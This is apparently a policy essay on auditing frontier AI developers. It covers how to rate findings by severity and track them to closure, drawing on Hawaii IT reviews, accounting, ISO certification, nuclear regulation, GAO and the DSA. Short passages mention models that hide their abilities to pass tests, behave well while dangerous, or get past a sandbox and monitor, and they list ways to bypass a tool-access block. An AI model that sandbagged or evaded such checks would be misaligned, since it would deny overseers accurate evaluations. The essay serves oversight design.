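The arrows can also mislead. In July 2025 the project was 80 days behind schedule. The state approved a new schedule in August, and in September the reviewers reported that the project was "on track" and improving. Some of the improvement was real, since staff had fixed defects and cut one month-end job from 13 hours to 90 minutes. But the delay disappeared because the state had changed the date. By late April the project was 84 days behind the new schedule. (July 3 is 122 calendar days after March 3, so the 84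 days probably exclude weekends and holidays.) The reviewers do include a page that shows the old schedules beside the current one.

The reviewers eventually closed most of the open findings, and the number fell from nine in September to three in April. All three remaining findings were officially rated moderate, and the oldest dated from March 2024. Rose called its last open recommendation a "low-severity monitoring item," although the heading still listed the finding as moderate.

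The reviewers may also have kept the state from paying too early. In June 2025 they warned that the state was paying Protech on an outdated schedule, regardless of progress. In September the state approved a new payment plan, which moved the start of the post-launch payments from September 2025 to March 2026. This is some of the clearest evidence in the reports that the state acted on a warning, although a new launch date might have led to a new payment plan anyway.

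### High-rated problems that didn't move

The business registration project shows what can happen to findings with a high rating. The Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs first put it on hold in August 2023, after the state had paid more than $500,000, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii Halts Work on Another Computer System Upgrade* (2023). In November 2024 it was on hold again. Public Consulting Group (2025) warned that the project could fail without proper corrective action, and gave three issues a high rating:

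1. The project kept repeating mistakes because nobody had captured the lessons of earlier phases.
2. The parties did not agree on what had to change.
3. Planning for each short cycle of development was unclear.

The firm defines a high-rated issue as one that needs immediate action. In the January 2025 report, all three issues were still open and rated high. All 29 recommendations had the same status as in November, and work on nine had not started.

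Even so, Public Consulting Group lowered the project's overall risk rating to yellow in January. The contractor had found a new subcontractor and said it intended to fix the earlier problems. The reviewers planned to reassess the risks once they had seen the details. The long pause partly explains the lack of progress, but it doesn't justify a better rating. The reviewers could have waited for the contractor to make at least one of the changes it had promised.

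Nobody seems to have checked these reports very carefully. In both November and January, the dashboard showed nine open findings, but the list contained 11. Both reports also had the title of finding 16 above the recommendations for finding 12. These errors are small, but they suggest that someone copied much of the November report into January's.

### Whether legislators used the reports

Both reports reached the legislature too late for a timely response. Their cover letters are dated December 10, 2025, more than a year after the end of the month the first report covers. The January report gave October 2025 as the target for launching a basic version of the system, and that date had already passed.

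The delay may not have broken the ten-day rule, because the statute doesn't count time before the chief information officer receives a report. The delay was visible on the Office of Enterprise Technology Services' public list, *Independent Verification and Validation Reports*. One version of the list included child support reports up to August 2025 but business registration reports only up to July 2024.

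The child support reports reached legislators faster, but the delays grew. Accuity finished the April 2026 report on May 27, and the letter to legislators is dated July 15. The report explained what staff still had to finish before the July 3 launch, but legislators got it 12 days after the launch, too late to ask about that work.

There is little public evidence that legislators used the reports, even those that arrived promptly. *People, Process and Technology* (2024), a set of slides for a legislative briefing, marks some projects "IV&V", which shows that they had outside reviewers but not what the reviewers found. Journalists used the reports more visibly. Civil Beat quoted Accuity's warning that the first pause in the business registration project would increase its cost, scope and duration.

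Hawaii's new benefits system also fell behind schedule despite years of reports. The state lists 85 monthly reports on the human services department's systems modernization, from August 2018 to August 2025. Civil Beat (2025) reported that errors in testing had prevented a statewide rollout planned for the previous fall, and that the department had to restart the project again. Without the new system, the state's error rate in food assistance exceeded 20% two years in a row, while the federal government considers 6% acceptable.

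The IV&V reports clearly weren't enough to make the state fix problems or stop a failing project. But these failures don't prove that IV&V is useless. The chief information officer chooses which projects to review and may well choose the riskiest, so reviewed projects could fail more often even if the reviews help. Nobody knows how the benefits system would have turned out without reviews.

### What would work for AI

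An AI auditor could adopt Hawaii's findings log almost unchanged. The hypothetical developer's three late cyber tests would be an issue, because they had already happened, and the chance of another would be a risk. The auditor might recommend making the software block tools until someone records a finished test and, separately, checking what the three models did during the 34 days. The developer could finish the check in a week while the software change stayed open. The log would list both, with dated updates and the original severity beside the current one.

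Hawaii also has an agreed contract and test plan, which AI auditors lack. Accuity's *Monthly IV&V Review Report* (2025) for June shows why these matter. Eight critical defects remained. Protech fixed four and lowered the ratings of the other four, using a new scale it had introduced without discussing it with the agency. The new scale left out the test plan's "critical" level of urgency, which was for defects that must stop the project until they are fixed. After the parties met, Protech agreed to return to the plan's definitions.

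Without an agreed plan, the parties could have argued about this for months. A frontier developer usually writes its own definition of a serious incident, so an auditor should report any change to that definition that makes old problems look less serious.

The state is also Protech's customer, so agency staff can refuse to accept unfinished work and the state can change when it pays. The public has no such contract with a frontier developer, so if a high-rated finding from an AI audit stayed open for a year, legislators would need another way to make the developer act.

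Validation depends less on a specification than any other part of IV&V. For the oldest open finding on the child support project, the reviewers wrote "N/A" where they would normally cite a standard. The finding concerns the new system's file exchanges with other agencies. Those agencies will leave the old mainframe at different times, so staff will have to rework the connections after launch. The reviewers could see without a standard that this could cause delays and extra costs.

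Validation also revealed many problems that earlier testing had missed. In September 2025 the project's system testing was 93% complete, but about 40% of the test scripts failed when agency staff tried the system on their own tasks. Some scripts may have failed because staff were unfamiliar with the new system. By the end of April, 1,796 of 1,826 scripts had passed.

An AI auditor can't rely on users in the same way, because a dangerous model may behave well for months, whereas a caseworker will notice a wrong payment quickly. But the auditor can still check whether a safeguard works. For instance, the auditor could run the hypothetical developer's cyber test on a model that outside experts already know is good at hacking. If the test rated that model harmless, even the nine tests that finished on time would be of very little use. If the test flagged it, the auditor would know that the test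 works on at least one kind of dangerous model, though a model that deliberately hid its abilities might still pass.

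## How findings should be rated by severity

A severity rating is more useful when it determines who must fix the problem, how soon, and who else hears about it. A restaurant inspector who finds a cracked floor tile and a broken refrigerator full of chicken needs at least two ratings, because the owner can replace the tile next month but has to throw out the chicken today. Reviewers in Hawaii, by contrast, can give a finding the highest rating without anyone having to act on it.

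A severity scale needs about as many grades as there are different responses to findings. If "moderate" and "high" findings go to the same manager with the same deadline, arguing over which word applies is a waste of time.

### Fragments of a scale in AI law

Lawmakers have so far written only parts of a severity scale for AI. An Illinois auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations." Findings are therefore graded only as material or not, and the auditor does not have to report which material deviation is worst.

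The FRONTIER Act would add a top grade, "imminent catastrophic risk," which would trigger the Act's emergency process. The grade would not cover serious weaknesses that don't yet pose an imminent risk.

No AI audit standard published in 2026 appears to define severity grades for findings. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade audits rather than individual findings. California is still working out its standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet created the standards body they plan. AI auditors will have to borrow a severity scale from an older field or write their own.

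### Weaknesses in financial controls

Auditors of US public companies grade faults in the controls that keep the accounts accurate. They use the three grades in the PCAOB standard *AS 2201* (2007). The audit committee in the table is the part of the company's board that oversees its accounts.

| Grade | Definition | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in their normal work, to "prevent or detect misstatements on a timely basis" | Management, in writing; the audit committee learns that management has been told |
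| Significant deficiency | One or more deficiencies "less severe than a material weakness, yet important enough to merit attention" from those who oversee financial reporting | The audit committee, in writing |
| Material weakness | One or more deficiencies that create a "reasonable possibility" that a material misstatement will escape prevention or timely detection | Management and the audit committee, in writing, and shareholders, through an adverse opinion |

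Financial auditors grade a finding by what could go wrong, whether or not anything has. If one clerk controls both a company's cash and the records of it, the auditor can report a material weakness even if the clerk has never stolen anything. This approach suits AI well, because auditors should be able to call a safeguard seriously weak without waiting for a catastrophe.

Auditors also don't have to put a percentage on "reasonable possibility." That leaves room for argument, so the PCAOB lists some warning signs of a material weakness. One is fraud by senior managers, whatever the amount. An AI auditor could likewise treat an executive's falsification of a test date as a warning sign, even if the test was unimportant, because nobody could then trust the other dates.

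A financial auditor must look for material weaknesses but does not have to look for less severe deficiencies, and so should not report that there were no less severe ones. The same rule would help readers of AI audits.

### Major and minor nonconformities

Firms that certify management systems, including those built on ISO 42001, rate each unmet requirement, or *nonconformity*, as major or minor. It is major if it "affects the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results," and minor if it does not. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 3* (2016), a set of training slides on the standard, gives two situations that may justify a major rating: significant doubt that the company has effective control of a process, and a group of minor nonconformities that concern the same requirement and together suggest a systemic failure.

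Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, the certifier only has to review and accept the company's plan to correct it.

European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* describes a dispute caused by this difference. A company's management review had left out two required subjects, including whether its actions to address risks had worked. The certifier rated the omission minor because the quality department could show that it was managing those subjects. The company added the subjects to a template and promised to use it the following year, and the certifier issued the certificate. RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, objected that the certifier had certified a company it knew was not meeting every requirement. RvA wanted any unmet requirement to count as major.

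RvA's rule would be easy to apply, but it would delay a certificate over a missing line in a template. European Accreditation defended the two grades and replied that the answer depends on context, since companies may want different results from their management systems. This could be a problem for AI, because if a developer's stated goal were to release well-documented models on schedule, a skipped safety test might not affect the "intended results". A regulator that adopted this scale should therefore specify the intended result rather than leave it to the developer.

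### The nuclear regulator's colors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates many reactor findings by how much they increase the risk of an accident. *Core damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core. *Large early release frequency* counts only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Containment Integrity Significance Determination Process* (2026).

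| Color | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| White | From 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| Yellow | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | From 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | 1 in 10,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 or more |

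The limits for large releases are ten times stricter, since these accidents could quickly kill people outside the plant.

How long a fault lasts also matters. The increase for the year is

(frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × fraction of the year the fault lasted.

Suppose a reactor normally has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, and a broken pump raises it to 1 in 10,000. If the pump is broken for 34 days, the chance of core damage rises by about 8 in 1 million and the finding is white. If it is broken for six months, the chance rises by 45 in 1 million and the finding is yellow.

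The plant's operator must correct even green findings. If a finding has a worse color, the NRC may inspect the plant more closely. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) says the purpose of rating findings is to decide what the agency's staff should do next, so they can stop refining an estimate once more precision wouldn't change the response.

AI auditors can't copy the NRC's numbers, because they have nothing like its detailed risk models of individual plants. But the NRC uses expert judgment instead of numbers to assign colors to some other kinds of finding.

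### Why grids put risks in the wrong order

Many organizations rate risks on a grid, with likelihood along one side and consequence along the other. This is a simple example, using yearly likelihoods:

| Likelihood | Loss under $1 million | Loss of $1 million to $100 million | Loss over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 20% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

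A 10% chance of losing $10 million is medium, because it is in the middle band both ways. A 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion is also medium, because the lowest likelihood is paired with the highest loss. But the expected yearly losses are very different:

0.10 × $10 million = $1 million

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

The grid gives two risks the same rating even when one has ten times the expected loss of the other. It can also put risks in the wrong order. A 2% chance of losing $150 million is rated high, although its expected loss is only $3 million. A company that dealt with its high-rated findings first would leave the $10 billion risk until later.

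Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these are general mathematical problems. Typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Cox also found that they can lead to worse-than-random decisions when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI risks probably follow that pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe.

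More bands would help. For example, a separate column for losses over $1 billion would distinguish the two medium risks above. But an auditor would still have to choose the inputs, and revising the chance of a catastrophe from 0.9% to 1.1% would move the finding from medium to high. Cox warned that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, lists "centering bias," a preference for the middle grades, among the known flaws of grids.

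Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that grids have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting quick results in a facilitated workshop. That seems fair for sorting a long list of small problems, but quick results are a poor reason to use a grid for catastrophic risk, where the top band has no upper limit.

Judging how bad a failure would be can be as hard as judging how likely it is. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes testing dangerous AI systems by using safer systems as stand-ins. One of its stand-ins for a self-driving car is a weed-killing robot. If the robot's camera fails, it might spray poison on a vegetable, an animal or a person. The paper rates this failure anywhere from low to high, "depending on what is damaged or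 sprayed."

An auditor has to pick a grade, and could base it on what the robot could realistically have reached. The failure's severity might be low in a fenced cabbage field but would be high beside a playground. For the hypothetical developer's three late cyber tests, the auditor would ask which computers the models could reach with their tools.

Laplante and colleagues also score financial, social and human consequences separately, from 0 to 9. An auditor who did this could record a serious harm to privacy or elections without converting it to dollars. But their example scores are hard to believe. The robot vacuum cleaner gets a 9 for human risk, the same catastrophic score as the self-driving car, and the car gets a 0 for financial consequences. Auditors would need written examples of what each score means.

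### Counting the safeguards that remain

Auditors can often find out which safeguards were still working more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. A letter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a reactor that temporarily lost cooling while shut down. The operators restored cooling in time, with no actual safety consequence. The NRC still gave the finding a preliminary rating above green, its lowest level, noting that no automatic system was available to inject water and that the containment structure was not functional. The NRC also calculated the added risk, but the missing safeguards help explain why that risk was high.

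Accountants also consider *compensating controls*, which can catch an error that another control misses. A compensating control reduces the severity of a deficiency only if it works precisely enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. Similarly, a monitor that detects only very large data transfers would not make up for broken access controls on a small but dangerous file.

Suppose an attack by a model can succeed only if it gets past both a sandbox and a monitor. Each fails 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, so an attack succeeds 0.01% of the time. If the sandbox is broken, an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and if both are broken, it always succeeds. Each lost safeguard makes an attack 100 times more likely to succeed, so the auditor can rate the loss without knowing how often models attempt attacks.

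The example also shows why an auditor should consider findings together. If the sandbox and the monitor are both broken, an auditor who rated each fault as if the other safeguard still worked would report two dangers of 1%, when the real danger is 100%. Accountants combine related deficiencies before grading them. The NRC rates independent findings separately, even when they overlap in time, and adds them up later to decide how closely to oversee the plant. Its staff can depart from the total if following it would lead to the wrong response.

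The auditor should rate a finding by the worst realistic harm as well as the number of safeguards, and count only safeguards that someone has tested. A scale based only on the count would treat a model that could help build a weapon the same as one that gives bad cooking advice with the same number of safeguards. The count can also mislead because safeguards may share a weakness.

### Stating confidence separately

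Auditors should rate the severity of a finding separately from their confidence in it. Suppose an auditor sees signs that someone has copied a model's weights but can't confirm it. If it happened, it may be the worst problem in the company. With only one scale, the auditor might compromise on "moderate," the same rating as a confirmed fault in an incident form. The company should investigate the possible theft immediately but can correct the form by a set date, and rating the theft "high severity, low confidence" would make that difference clear.

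The NRC publishes one color for each finding and allows for uncertainty by using wide bands and requiring staff to explain their most influential assumptions. Still, if an increase in core damage frequency is estimated at 3 in 1 million, the finding is rated white, even if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way and the true color could be green, white or yellow. Readers would learn more from "white, possibly green or yellow" than from "white" alone, and estimates of AI risk are usually much less certain than the one in this example.

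NRC staff also may not deliberately lean toward the worst case just because they are uncertain. This need not be reckless, even for catastrophic risks, because the people who decide how to respond can be as cautious as they like. If the auditor has already raised the rating to be safe, those decision-makers might allow for the same uncertainty twice.

The auditor should say what the confidence rating covers. With the three late tests, the auditor can be almost certain of the dates and still know very little about the danger. If the company refused access to something, the auditor should mark it "not rated," like the gray rating in Hawaii.

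### Rating the three late tests

Nobody designed these scales for frontier AI, so the auditor has to substitute an AI harm for harms such as a false balance sheet or a damaged reactor core. Suppose the harm is a serious cyberattack by one of the hypothetical developer's models. The grid uses an invented loss of $200 million and the two invented risk estimates from the earlier discussion of criteria.

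| Scale | Likely rating | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial controls | Material weakness, if nothing in the software makes staff wait for the test | Significant deficiency, if a tested sandbox would reliably stop the attack |
| Certification | Major nonconformity, because three failures in 12 create significant doubt that the developer controls the process | Minor, if a block on early use normally works and the failures had unrelated causes |
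| Nuclear colors | Anything from green to red | The daily risk of an attack, which nobody can measure well |
| Grid | Medium at a 0.7% chance of an attack | High at a 1.7% chance |
| Remaining safeguards | Low, if the sandbox and monitor both worked for all 34 days | High, if neither did |

An exact threshold helps little without a good estimate, as the nuclear scale shows. If a serious cyberattack were as bad as core damage, the finding would be green only if the early use added less than about 3 in 100 million to the risk each day, and red if it added more than about 3 in 1 million. The lower of the two invented estimates, 0.02% a day, is nearly 70 times the threshold for red. No cyber test can distinguish between risks that small.

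The scales also disagree because they cover different periods. The nuclear method measures the danger during the 34 days, while the accounting and certification scales rate the failed process, which will also handle the next model. If the tests later showed that all three models were very poor at hacking, the danger during the 34 days would look small, but the missing block would be just as serious because the next model might be very good at it.

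The auditor should therefore rate the two parts of the finding separately. The auditor would rate the missing block a material weakness, with high confidence after requesting tools for an untested model and receiving them. The 34 days of early use would get a provisional rating, with low confidence, until someone had checked what the models did. For now, the accounting scale is the best starting point for AI, because auditors can use it without inventing a probability and each grade already determines who is told about the problem. Auditors would base the grade largely on which safeguards remained.

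### Pressure to lower the rating

The consequences for a company get sharply worse at certain severity ratings. A single material weakness requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion on the company's controls, and a major nonconformity delays a certificate. Managers have the most to gain from disputing findings just above these thresholds, and the auditor may want their business next year. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution readings that clustered just below the legal limit. AI findings could cluster at "significant deficiency", just below material weakness, for the same reason. It would be hard to tell how often auditors gave in, because a downgraded finding would look just like one that was never serious.

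An auditor can also hide a finding by renaming it. The certification standard forbids auditors from recording a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement." European Accreditation's *Question 39.1 Findings classification* (2020) addresses whether a certifier can add a category called "observation," which would require no corrective plan before certification. It allows extra categories if auditors can clearly tell them apart, but requires the certifier's definitions of major and minor to match the standard's. An AI standard should also forbid such relabeling, since a developer would much rather publish an observation than a finding.

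The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a good way of keeping bargaining out of its severity ratings. A plant's operator can submit information and, under certain conditions, appeal, but the staff may not treat these discussions as a negotiation. A panel of managers makes the final decision on significance, and the NRC publishes the reasons as far as security allows. An AI audit firm could likewise have people who don't work with the client choose the final ratings. It could publish the draft rating, the final one and the reason for any change. A regulator could then compare how often firms lower their ratings. Some downgrades are legitimate corrections, but a firm that lowered 40% of its ratings after hearing from clients would deserve a closer look if other firms lowered 10%.

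The NRC allows 255 days from identifying a problem to issuing a final rating, which would be too slow for AI because a developer might have replaced the model by then. An AI auditor should issue a provisional rating within days and revise it later. The NRC also issues preliminary ratings, and since May it has been able to offer operators a final rating straight away if they have nothing to add, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

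Auditors can also feel pressure to rate findings too high, because nobody will blame them for missing a disaster if they marked everything red. A board that receives 40 red findings can't tell which to fix first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission discourages overrating by requiring its staff to justify any rating above green.

Sometimes the scale itself changes, as it did when Hawaii's contractor redefined its critical defects. In May 2026, the NRC added questions and thresholds to its own scheme to help inspectors screen out minor problems, which do not count as findings. The NRC expects its revisions to produce fewer documented findings of very low safety significance, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In August, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) removed two grounds for rating radiation-exposure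 findings above green. One was a "substantial potential for overexposure," which now only qualifies a problem as more than minor.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) attributes the wider reforms, which also cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, to better industry performance, advances in technology, and direction from Congress and the president. These may be good reasons, but if the NRC reports fewer findings in 2027, readers won't know whether the cause was safer plants, fewer inspection hours, or lower ratings for the same problems. An AI regulator that changes its rating scale could avoid part of this confusion by having auditors rate each finding on both the old and new scales for a year.

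## How findings are followed until they are resolved

After an auditor rates a finding, the company has to fix the problem and someone has to check that the fix works. The check is easy to forget, because by then the company has usually announced the fix and its staff are busy with the next model.

### From draft to closure

The finding about the hypothetical developer's three late cyber tests might go through the stages below. The deadlines are invented.

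| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Draft | The auditor shows the developer the dates for the three models and asks it to point out any errors |
| Response | Within 10 days, the developer accepts the finding or explains what it disputes |
| Corrective action plan | The head of infrastructure promises that within 30 days the software will block tools until a finished test is on record. The head of security promises to check within a week what the three models did during the 34 days |
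| Fix | Engineers build the block. Until it works, one manager approves every request for tools |
| Retest | The auditor tries to get past the block, then checks the dates for later models |
| Closure | The auditor records that the problem is resolved, what evidence shows this, and what would reopen the finding |

The draft protects the developer from careless mistakes. If one of the early uses was really an automated check with no person involved, the auditor should learn this before publishing.

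The plan has to address the cause. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, also checks whether accounting firms fix their own faults. Its staff guidance, *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), explains that a fix is more likely to prevent a problem from recurring if the firm has thoughtfully analyzed the causes. A training session on the testing rule would help the hypothetical developer if its staff had never heard of the rule. If they knew the rule but were in a hurry, the software would still let them break it. When a problem keeps coming back, PCAOB staff may consider training and internal messages too weak on their own.

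Whether a company replies to a finding is poor evidence of whether it has fixed the problem. GAO auditors, writing as members of the public, reported accessibility problems to 23 federal agencies, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (2026). By May, 19 agencies had not replied, but the auditors checked again and found that 14 had fixed the problem, at least 10 of them without replying. The other nine, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had not fixed it.

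### Trying to get past the block

To retest the hypothetical developer's fix, the auditor would first request tools for a model with no test record. If the software refuses, the block works in the simplest case. The auditor should then try what a hurried engineer might try:

- submitting a blank record, or one for an unfinished test
- using the record of an earlier version of the model
- giving a copy of the model a new name
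- making the request from an administrator's account
- connecting the model to tools through a research system that the block does not cover

These attempts might take an afternoon, but they only show how the block works that day. An engineer could add an exception a month later, so the auditor also needs to sample later models and compare their test dates with the access logs.

The auditor would need a long time to tell from later test dates alone whether the fix works. The developer used to test a quarter of its models late. If the fix did nothing, the chance that the next *n* models would all be tested on time is 0.75^n, which is 32% for four models, 10% for eight and 4% for 11. At 12 models a year, the auditor would wait 11 months for reasonably strong evidence. It is even harder to detect that a fix is only partial. If staff still bypassed the block for one model in 12 on average, there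 would be a 35% chance of a whole year without a late test.

The auditor could reasonably close this part of the finding once every attempt to bypass the block had failed and the next four models had clean dates. The clean dates would be weak evidence on their own, but they would show that staff were using the software the auditor tested.

The 34 days of early use need separate evidence. The auditor would want to see logs of the commands the three models ran and the computers they contacted. If the developer had already deleted those logs, the auditor should record that nobody can establish what the models did, instead of recording that they did nothing wrong.

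### Who may close a finding

The developer can ask for a finding to be closed, but it shouldn't decide whether to close it. Its managers want the finding closed, and the engineers who built the block will tend to believe it works. The board committee required by the White House accord can press managers to act, but it is still part of the company. An auditor who helped design the block shouldn't test it either.

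The PCAOB sensibly has its inspection staff evaluate the fix and make a recommendation before its board decides. If the board decides against a firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a review. An AI audit firm could similarly have the person who tested the block recommend closing the finding, and have a colleague who doesn't work with the developer decide. For the most severe findings, a regulator could decide instead, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to close findings too easily.

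### When the developer does not fix the problem

The developer may reject the finding, arguing, for example, that one engineer trying a model for ten minutes is not "use." If the auditor is persuaded, they should withdraw that part of the finding and explain why. Otherwise the finding should stay open, with the developer's objection recorded beside it. GAO treats a recommendation as open if it is still valid and the agency has not fully implemented it, so an agency can't close one by disagreeing.

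The developer may instead agree with the finding but accept the risk, perhaps because the block would slow down research. Companies often do this, which is reasonable when they would bear the loss themselves. But if a model attacked a hospital, the hospital would bear much of the loss, and it never agreed to the risk. The auditor should therefore keep the finding open and mark it "risk accepted," with the name of the executive who accepted it, the reasons, and an expiry date for the decision. Without an expiry date, a decision about a model that is poor at hacking could still apply two years later to one that is very good at it.

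A developer can also retire a model before fixing it. If the hypothetical developer shut down all three models, the models could do no further harm as long as no copies were still running. The auditor should confirm that none are, and ask whether the developer used any of the three to train a newer model, which might have picked up the same faults. The missing block would remain a problem for the next model, and someone would still need to check the 34 days. "Model retired" is therefore a more accurate log entry than "resolved." Hawaii's reviewers closed one recommendation only after the deadline it concerned had passed, and a log that used the same word for that case and for a problem that had been fixed would hide the difference.

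### Why a fix may not last

The block is ordinary software, so it should keep working until someone changes it or finds a way around it. Fixes inside a model are less durable. Suppose an auditor finds that a model will help with a break-in if the user claims to be a security student. The developer trains the model to refuse, and it refuses in all 200 of the auditor's new attempts. Any further training changes the weights that this refusal depends on, so training the model to be more helpful with programming could unintentionally weaken it.

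The next model may start from entirely different weights. It will refuse only if the developer repeats the safety training and the training works again. The auditor also needs to vary the attempts, because a developer that trained its model on the original 200 attempts might have taught it to refuse only those.

Each closure should therefore state which model and software it covers and what would reopen the finding. For the hypothetical developer, the auditor could set these conditions:

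- **Reopen the finding** if any model gets tools before its cyber test is finished.
- **Retest the block** if the developer replaces the access software, allows an exception or adds a new way to connect models to tools.

If a model's behavior had a fault, the auditor would need to test for it again after further training and in each successor model. This would be a lot of work at a company that trains models constantly, so the auditor might automate most of the tests and reserve careful manual testing for major changes.

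A reopened finding should keep its original number and history, or the developer could present an old problem as a new one. The PCAOB's staff count a criticism as persistent if it appears in two reports in a row, or keeps appearing with a gap of one or two reports. If a firm tested assumptions badly in one kind of accounting estimate last year and in another kind this year, the staff would probably count that as the same problem. By this reasoning, a late biological-weapons test should reopen the finding about cyber tests if the same gap in the software allowed it.

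PCAOB staff expect more from a firm each time a problem returns, and may not accept the same type of fix twice. But they can still recommend a favorable decision after a recurrence if the firm made a strong effort and monitored the results. This is fair to an accounting firm that does thousands of audits and will always make some mistakes. It would be a poor rule for a safeguard against catastrophe, where the auditor should care more about whether the safeguard works than how hard the engineers tried.

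### Three ways to follow up

GAO, the PCAOB and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) each put a different kind of pressure on whoever has to fix a problem.

| | Who checks the fix | What the public sees | What happens if nobody fixes the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | GAO, generally at least once a year | The status of open recommendations, in an online database | The recommendation stays in the database |
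| PCAOB | PCAOB staff and then its board, after 12 months | Nothing, if the board is satisfied | The board publishes the criticism |
| DSA | Possibly the next yearly auditor | The platform's plan, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation | The platform may get another negative opinion |

Agencies had implemented 77% of GAO's past recommendations in fiscal year 2025, just short of GAO's 80% target, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. That year, GAO began measuring implementation over five years instead of four because agencies now need longer to deal with complex problems. The extra year should raise the rate, so the 77% isn't directly comparable with earlier figures. When GAO announced its 2026 results in November, it highlighted $62.5 billion in financial benefits but did not mention the implementation rate.

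A rate like this can hide the most important failures. A developer that fixed nine minor problems but left its model weights unguarded would have resolved 90% of its findings. GAO reduces this problem by marking some recommendations as priorities, and in fiscal 2025 it sent letters about them to the heads of 31 departments and agencies.

Counting partial fixes can also make a resolution rate look better. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* gives another figure of 77%, for its work on duplicated and overlapping federal programs. Of 2,148 items, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 1,538 (72%) and partly addressed 124, and the 77% includes both. An AI auditor should count full and partial fixes separately, because a safeguard with one known way around it is only a partial fix.

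Publicity doesn't always produce action. Congress itself has 277 open recommendations from GAO, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news article from May. Of these, 154 have been open for more than five years, and the oldest, about food safety, has been open for nearly 25.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) initially leaves its criticisms of an accounting firm's quality controls out of the public inspection report. The firm then has 12 months to address them to the board's satisfaction. If it doesn't, the board publishes the criticisms. The PCAOB's *Remediation* page links to a list of these firms. This gives firms a good reason to fix problems before their clients can read about them.

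But a firm can satisfy the board without finishing the fix, because the board looks for good faith, suitable steps and "reasonable progress." The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that publication reflects a firm's effort and progress on particular criticisms and is not a broad judgment of the firm. If a criticism stays private, outsiders can't tell whether the firm solved the problem or was still working on it.

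This secrecy makes it harder to judge how well the PCAOB's system works. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes astonishing improvements in the latest inspection reports on the four largest accounting firms. The firms may have become much better at auditing, or a deregulatory SEC may have weakened the PCAOB. The commentary says any explanation is speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public.

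Twelve months would also be too long for AI, because if nothing changed at the hypothetical developer, it would build another 12 models in that time and probably test three of them late. A short private period could still be useful when publishing a weakness would help attackers. The PCAOB expects firms it inspects every year to share a preliminary plan within 60 days, and an AI regulator could reasonably demand one much sooner for a severe finding.

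Under the DSA, when an audit opinion on a large online platform is not positive, the auditor must include operational recommendations, as DSA Observatory notes. The platform responds in an audit implementation report. Google's report describes what the company has done or will do about each recommendation, and explains why it won't follow some of them. These explanations let outsiders challenge a refusal, which they couldn't do under the PCAOB's system.

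Meta (2024) reported that it had fixed two problems from its first audit. One was that Facebook Dating had not let users turn off recommendations based on their activity. Meta was still working on three others, which concerned missing details in its transparency report. An outsider could check these specific claims, but they are Meta's account of its own work.

In the audit report published by X (2025), the auditor warned that it had not examined X's implementation report. The audit report is dated September 1, 2025, and X (2025) issued its implementation report the same month, which was too soon for anyone to test whether the fixes had lasted. The next yearly audit could check this if the auditor went back to each earlier finding.

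An AI regulator could publish a list of open findings, as GAO does, and set a firm deadline for resolving them, as the PCAOB does. It would still have to require a retest, because a public plan and a deadline can't show whether a fix works.

### What Illinois and California leave out

An Illinois auditor's report must include "any recommendations" for improving the developer's compliance. The Illinois text sets no deadline for acting on them and doesn't require anyone to retest a fix. The next yearly audit must examine compliance again, but the auditor doesn't have to report what happened to earlier findings. If the hypothetical developer ignored the recommendation to build a block, the attorney general could seek to penalize it for breaking its framework, but not for ignoring the recommendation.

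Illinois is much stricter about following up on employees' warnings. A large developer must let safety staff report violations of the Act anonymously, and must give whoever made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share these reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A safety researcher who reported the three late tests would therefore get monthly updates, but the auditor who found the same problem would have no right to updates.

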